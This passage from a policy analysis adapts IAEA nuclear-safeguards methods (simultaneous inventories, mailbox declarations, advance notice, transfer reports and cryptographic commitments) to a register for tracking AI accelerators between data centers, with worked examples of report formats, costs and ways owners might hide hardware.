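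Taking inventories at the same time, instead of verifying shipments between facilities, can save a lot of inspection effort. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, describe a four-year trial in Canada that covered four plants handling bulk uranium and a large number of reactors. The IAEA estimated that verifying the shipments between them would take 250 to 1,000 inspection days a year. Taking the inventories at the same time, or nearly so, required 8 extra days a year. When the dates could not quite coincide, the agency used temporary measures such as unannounced inspections. In South Korea in 1989, treating one fuel plant and its eight reactors as a zone halved the inspection effort at the plant, though the simultaneous count was easier than usual because only two of the reactors had fresh fuel in stock. A study of a model fuel cycle with 25 facilities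 found a smaller saving of about 30 percent.

Transfer reports are still useful in a zone. The Canadian saving came from not inspecting shipments, and a state can still report them. Hakkila and colleagues expected states to keep reporting by facility even when the agency verified only the zone. They also warned that a discrepancy in a zone is difficult to trace to a particular facility. If inspectors find 90,000 accelerators in a zone that should hold 100,000, for example, they can use the transfer reports to decide whether to question A or B first.

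Higinbotham, de Montmollin and Gupta (1985), in *Concept for Fuel-Cycle Based Safeguards*, proposed dividing a country's whole fuel cycle into three zones. According to Sanborn and Lu, they thought the approach would benefit from better and faster reporting, and that data on flows between facilities could reveal what no single facility's accounts would. Higinbotham and Fishbone (1986), in *Zone Approaches to International Safeguards of a Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, looked for reasonable approaches between the extremes of verifying flows and stocks at every accounting area and verifying them only for the zone as a whole. For accelerators, a sensible middle course would be to have owners report every move and to check the reports with an occasional simultaneous count.

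Simultaneous counts get harder as the number of sites grows. Forty data centers would need forty teams on the same day. In a 1987 paper that Sanborn and Lu summarize, Petit rejected zones for this reason and preferred to choose inspections at random.

Random inspections need protection against operators changing their accounts at the last minute. In a 1993 trial at a Westinghouse fuel plant in the United States, the operator declared each item by fax and on a tamper-indicating computer before it knew whether inspectors would come. The IAEA calls this a mailbox declaration. Inspectors made eight random visits in about six months, and the trial largely succeeded, although a small percentage of items came and went too quickly to be inspected. An earlier trial at a General Electric plant had no mailbox, and the IAEA concluded that it could not reach its goal of verifying all the flows.

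How much warning inspectors give also matters. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA gives at least a week's notice of routine inspections at most facilities and 24 hours at those with the most sensitive material, though it may make some visits unannounced. A week is plenty of time to truck 10,000 accelerators to another site, since they fill only about 139 racks of 72 accelerators each. Hakkila and colleagues say inspectors must arrive before an operator who gets the first hint of a visit could put things back in order. Two hours' notice, as at General Electric, would probably be short enough for data centers that are more than a short drive apart.

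### Total, model, rack or serial number

Suppose 2 million accelerators move in a year, in 2,000 shipments of 1,000 each. The sender's reports could describe them in four ways:

| Unit | Lines per year | What a check could reveal | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site total | 2,000 | A shortage that nobody has filled | How big the site is |
| Count by model | 2,000 or slightly more | New accelerators swapped for old ones | How modern the site is |
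| Rack number | 28,000 | Whole racks borrowed from elsewhere | Which racks move together |
| Serial number | 2 million | Individual accelerators borrowed or swapped | Each accelerator's history, including repairs |

Totals are easy to report and reveal the least, but they fail in the example of A and B. Counts by model also fail unless the borrowed accelerators are the wrong model. Rack numbers would expose the 139 borrowed racks, but an owner could still hide 1,000 accelerators by removing four from each of 250 racks and leaving the racks in place.

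Serial numbers are the only unit that covers all these cases. A year's reports would list 2 million of them, which at 100 characters per line is only about 200 megabytes. It is harder to read the numbers off the hardware correctly and to persuade companies to hand them over.

It is probably best to record accelerators individually but report their transfers by rack. If the register kept a current list of the accelerators in each rack, a transfer report would need to name only the racks. If 14 racks moved from B to A, the report would have 14 lines, and the register would automatically reassign all 1,008 serial numbers. The same method could work for servers that travel without a rack.

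### Where one site ends and another begins

The boundary of a site determines which moves count as transfers, so the inspectorate should draw it, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. A site should be small enough for inspectors to count all the hardware in it before anyone could move some from one part to another. Six buildings behind one fence could be a single site if a team can count them all in one visit, or can seal five while it counts the sixth. The owner could then move racks between the buildings every week without reporting it. Two buildings 8 kilometers apart should be separate sites, even if one company owns both and runs them as one cluster.

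If a company asks for a larger site, the inspectorate could agree, provided the company accepts simultaneous counts at all the buildings. Canada's zone relied on the same bargain.

The register also has to cover repair shops, warehouses and server assemblers, though not as strictly as data centers. INFCIRC/153 has lighter rules for nuclear material outside the main facilities. For that material, the state gives the IAEA the user's name and address, a general description of the use, and the accounting procedures. A repair shop could register in much the same way.

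Sanborn and Lu point out that a simultaneous count must also verify material in transit. A register of accelerators could have a separate account for those on trucks between data centers. The departure report would move the accelerators from B to that account, and the arrival report would move them from there to A. The three balances would always add up to 100,000, and the regulator could call the owner about any accelerators that stayed in transit longer than planned.

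### Small shipments and spare parts

If owners had to report only shipments of 1,000 or more accelerators, they could avoid reporting by sending 999 at a time. For exports, INFCIRC/153 deals with this by adding up small shipments to the same country over three months. It sets no minimum for transfers within a country, and a register of accelerators doesn't need one either. It is simpler to require owners to report every move and give them more time to report small ones.

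A minimum makes more sense for deciding which sites to register. The proposals set very different minimums. The draft treaty would cover anything above the equivalent of 16 H100s, while Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Scher and Thiergart think distributed training may require monitoring even relatively small data centers. A country could start with sites of several thousand accelerators and lower the minimum once the register worked.

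Owners could report small shipments, such as spare parts, in a combined weekly list, but a monthly list would be too infrequent. Suppose a site with 50,000 accelerators replaces 7 percent of them a year with parts from elsewhere, which is 3,500 a year, or 67 a week. If the owner reports them every week, at most 67 are missing from the register, and 20 checks give a false alarm less than 3 percent of the time. With a 45-day delay, about 430 would be missing and the false alarm rate would be about 16 percent.

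The weekly list could cover any shipment smaller than one rack. Once a site's small shipments added up to more than a rack's worth in a week, the deadline for large shipments would apply. Otherwise an owner could send out 71 accelerators every day and report none of them until the end of the week.

For each repair, the list would need the serial number of the unit sent out, where it went, and the serial number of its replacement. Most manufacturers presumably send back a different unit, so waiting for the original to return would needlessly leave thousands of cases open.

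### Notice before a move, or a report after it

Even a deadline of one working day leaves a gap. If a state moves 10,000 accelerators from A to B on Wednesday night and inspectors find them at B on Thursday morning, the state can say its report is not due until that evening. It could still file a report of the move that looks honest, because inspectors have already been to A.

It could go further and report an exchange, with 10,000 accelerators going from A to B and another 10,000 going from B to A. The accelerators reported as sent to A are really the ones in the hidden building. Both sites keep a book inventory of 50,000, and every serial number that inspectors check at B is now on B's list. The inspectors would have to return to A to find anything wrong.

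Advance notice of large moves would make both tricks much riskier. If the owner had to announce any move of 1,000 or more accelerators two working days ahead, an unannounced move on Wednesday night would itself be a violation. An announced exchange would be worse for the state, because an inspector could go to B and ask to see the 10,000 accelerators before they were loaded.

The nuclear rules on advance notice of exports are a good model. The state normally notifies the IAEA at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The agency can then identify, measure and seal the material, but it may not delay the shipment. Advance notice is less of a burden than the approval the draft treaty would require. For moves within a country, two days' notice would probably be enough if the inspectors are already based there.

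With advance notice, more people know when a truck full of valuable hardware will be on the road, so the notice should give the date and the number of accelerators but not the route. An owner whose cooling system fails can't wait two days, and should be able to move the hardware at once and report it the same day.

After that, site B would report the departure and site A the arrival, each by the end of the next working day. That is as fast as the American rules require for nuclear shipments and radioactive sources, so operators in those fields have at least some experience meeting such a deadline.

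### Correcting mistakes

The IAEA's glossary lists corrections, measured discards and transfers to waste among the entries that an operator can use to adjust its accounts and hide a diversion if nobody verifies them. The equivalents for accelerators are a corrected transfer report and a claim that a chip has been scrapped.

A regulator still wants companies to admit their mistakes, so it could accept any correction without penalty if the company files it before learning of an inspection. If inspectors have already found the discrepancy, a correction should not close the case until somebody has seen the accelerator or proof of its destruction. If a correction reduces the reported number shipped, somebody should also check the sender's stock, a lesson from the uranium at Isfahan. Inspectors could check larger samples at a company that keeps filing late corrections.

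### A sample report

Suppose 14 racks with 72 accelerators each leave B on 28 March and reach A on 30 March, where the staff find one accelerator missing. The two reports could look like this:

| Field | B's departure report | A's arrival report |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer number | T-0417 | T-0417 |
| From and to | B to A | B to A |
| Date and time | 28 March, 21:40 | 30 March, 06:15 |
| Advance notice | 26 March | not needed |
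| Reason | relocation | blank |
| Expected arrival | 30 March | blank |
| Model | NVL72 | NVL72 |
| Racks | 14, numbers attached | 14, numbers attached |
| Accelerators | 1,008 | 1,007 |
| How the site read the serial numbers | from the rack lists | from the hardware, after installation |
| Exceptions | none | one serial number missing |
| Site's book inventory, before and after | 50,000 → 48,992 | 50,000 → 51,007 |
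| In-transit account afterwards | 1,008 | 1 |
| Contact | shared address at B | shared address at A |

The report is shorter than the nuclear form because it doesn't need weights or isotopes. It adds the reason for the move, to distinguish relocations from repairs, sales and scrapping. It also adds the expected arrival date, which reports on radioactive sources include too.

The missing accelerator stays in the in-transit account under its own serial number. Perhaps a technician at B removed it on 27 March and forgot to update the rack's list. B would then file a correction that refers to T-0417, somebody would confirm that the accelerator was at B, and B's book inventory would rise to 48,993. The other 1,007 accelerators would not have to wait for this.

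If A's staff read the numbers from the hardware only after installing the racks, they might need more than a day. In that case A could report the racks on arrival and confirm the accelerators within a week.

### What the reports would cost

Reporting should take less than one full-time job for the whole country. The 2,000 shipments need 4,000 reports, one from the sender and one from the receiver. At seven minutes each, the average for reports on radioactive sources, that is about 470 hours a year. If scanning a rack takes a minute at each end, 28,000 racks add about 930 hours. The total of 1,400 hours leaves out the software and the advance notices.

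Correcting errors would cost more. If one serial number in a thousand is wrong and each mistake takes an hour to resolve, 2 million moves create 2,000 hours of work. Inspections would cost even more, but a government that wants to verify its data centers has to pay for those with or without transfer reports. Under INFCIRC/153, IAEA member states pay their own costs, and the agency reimburses extraordinary expenses that result from its specific requests. Companies would probably want a similar rule.

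### Protecting trade secrets

Companies have a stronger objection on secrecy. Transfer reports would show where a company was expanding, how quickly it was replacing old hardware and, over time, how often its accelerators failed, and competitors would pay for that information. The reports would not contain models, data or code, which Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with protecting from theft.

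Besides the general duty of confidentiality in INFCIRC/153, the nuclear system has other precedents for protecting sensitive information. The IAEA can agree to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, without taking a copy. Under an additional protocol, a state can also ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, provided they can still do their job. A company could similarly keep its serial number lists on its own premises and show inspectors only the entries they ask about, but it could then alter the lists while the inspectors were on their way.

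Cryptography can prevent this. Every night, the company's computer could combine its list with some random numbers and calculate a short fingerprint, which it sends to the inspectorate. Nobody can reconstruct the list from the fingerprint, and if the company changes the list afterwards, it will no longer match. Cryptographers call this a commitment. When inspectors pick an accelerator at B, the company reveals the entry for that accelerator, together with about 16 intermediate fingerprints that connect it to the one the inspectorate already has. The other 49,999 entries stay secret. This would serve the same purpose as the fax and the tamper-indicating computer at Westinghouse, but disclose less.

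Separate committed lists for A and B would make borrowing possible again, because the company could put the same 10,000 serial numbers on both and the inspectors could not see the duplicates. A single list for all of the company's sites, with one entry per serial number and one site named in each entry, would prevent this. The company would also have to disclose how many accelerators moved between each pair of sites, or it could carry out the false exchange between A and B unnoticed. It could therefore keep secret which accelerators moved, but not that a large move took place.

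A simpler option is to give the inspectorate the full list, encrypted, and let the company keep the key. Inspectors would have the data immediately but could read it only with the company's help, which the company or its government might refuse during a crisis. Splitting the key between the national regulator and a third party would reduce that risk but require trusting more people.

Disclosure can also come later than the report. A company could commit to its list today and reveal the full list after a year, when the information has less commercial value. Inspectors could check individual entries in the meantime and look for patterns in the full record afterwards. Or the national regulator could receive everything immediately, while a foreign government learned only the site totals and the results of inspections. Companies would probably find this easiest to accept, but it requires the most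 trust from the foreign government, which would rely on inspectors to tell it if the totals were false.

### Reports as a list of targets

Committed lists and delays help less with Iran's worry that an enemy could use the reports to choose targets. Inspectors can't visit a site without knowing where it is. If a hostile government takes part in the inspections, it will learn roughly how many accelerators each large site has, however well the company encrypts its lists.

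The locations can still have some protection, because nobody needs to publish the reports and a rival government does not need to know about each move on the day it happens. An agreement could let a state under attack keep the new locations secret for a fixed period, as long as it sends a commitment to them at once. The state would later have to reveal where the accelerators had been, and could not invent the answer afterwards. This would not show what the accelerators did in the meantime, and a rival might refuse to allow any delay. But a government that fears attack could safely send the commitment, which would leave better evidence than the IAEA has about Iran's uranium.

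### Doing without transfer reports

Inspectors have to count the accelerators anyway, so owners might not need to report movements. They could instead submit a complete list of serial numbers for each site at regular intervals. A full list corrects all earlier mistakes at once, nobody has to match departures with arrivals, and a forgotten report can't leave a case open for years.

How well this works depends on how often owners submit the lists. If they submit one every 90 days, the latest list is 45 days old on average, so at 10 percent movement a year it produces roughly the same 22 percent of false alarms as the slow transfer reports. If only 0.8 percent of accelerators move each year, the figure is about 2 percent. Quarterly lists and simultaneous counts could therefore be enough for a country with a few large sites and little movement. Each count would be manageable, since 50,000 accelerators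 fill about 700 racks, and inspectors would need to check 115 serial numbers to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that belonged elsewhere if 1,000 did.

If accelerators moved more, companies would have to send the lists much more often. A list sent every two days is one day old on average, which matches transfer reports with a one-day delay. Many companies presumably have software that could produce such a list every night. The regulator's computer could then compare each list with the previous night's to identify what had moved.

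The best argument against a separate duty to report movements is that if every site submits its full list nightly, a transfer report adds little to the inspectors' ability to detect borrowing. But it does add the intended destination, the expected arrival and a statement for which somebody can be held responsible. If 1,000 accelerators disappear from B's list on 28 March, nightly lists alone don't show whether they are on their way to A, to a repair shop or to a buyer abroad. The regulator would have to ask B, and if the accelerators had been hidden, each day it waited for an answer would allow another 24,000 chip-hours of use.
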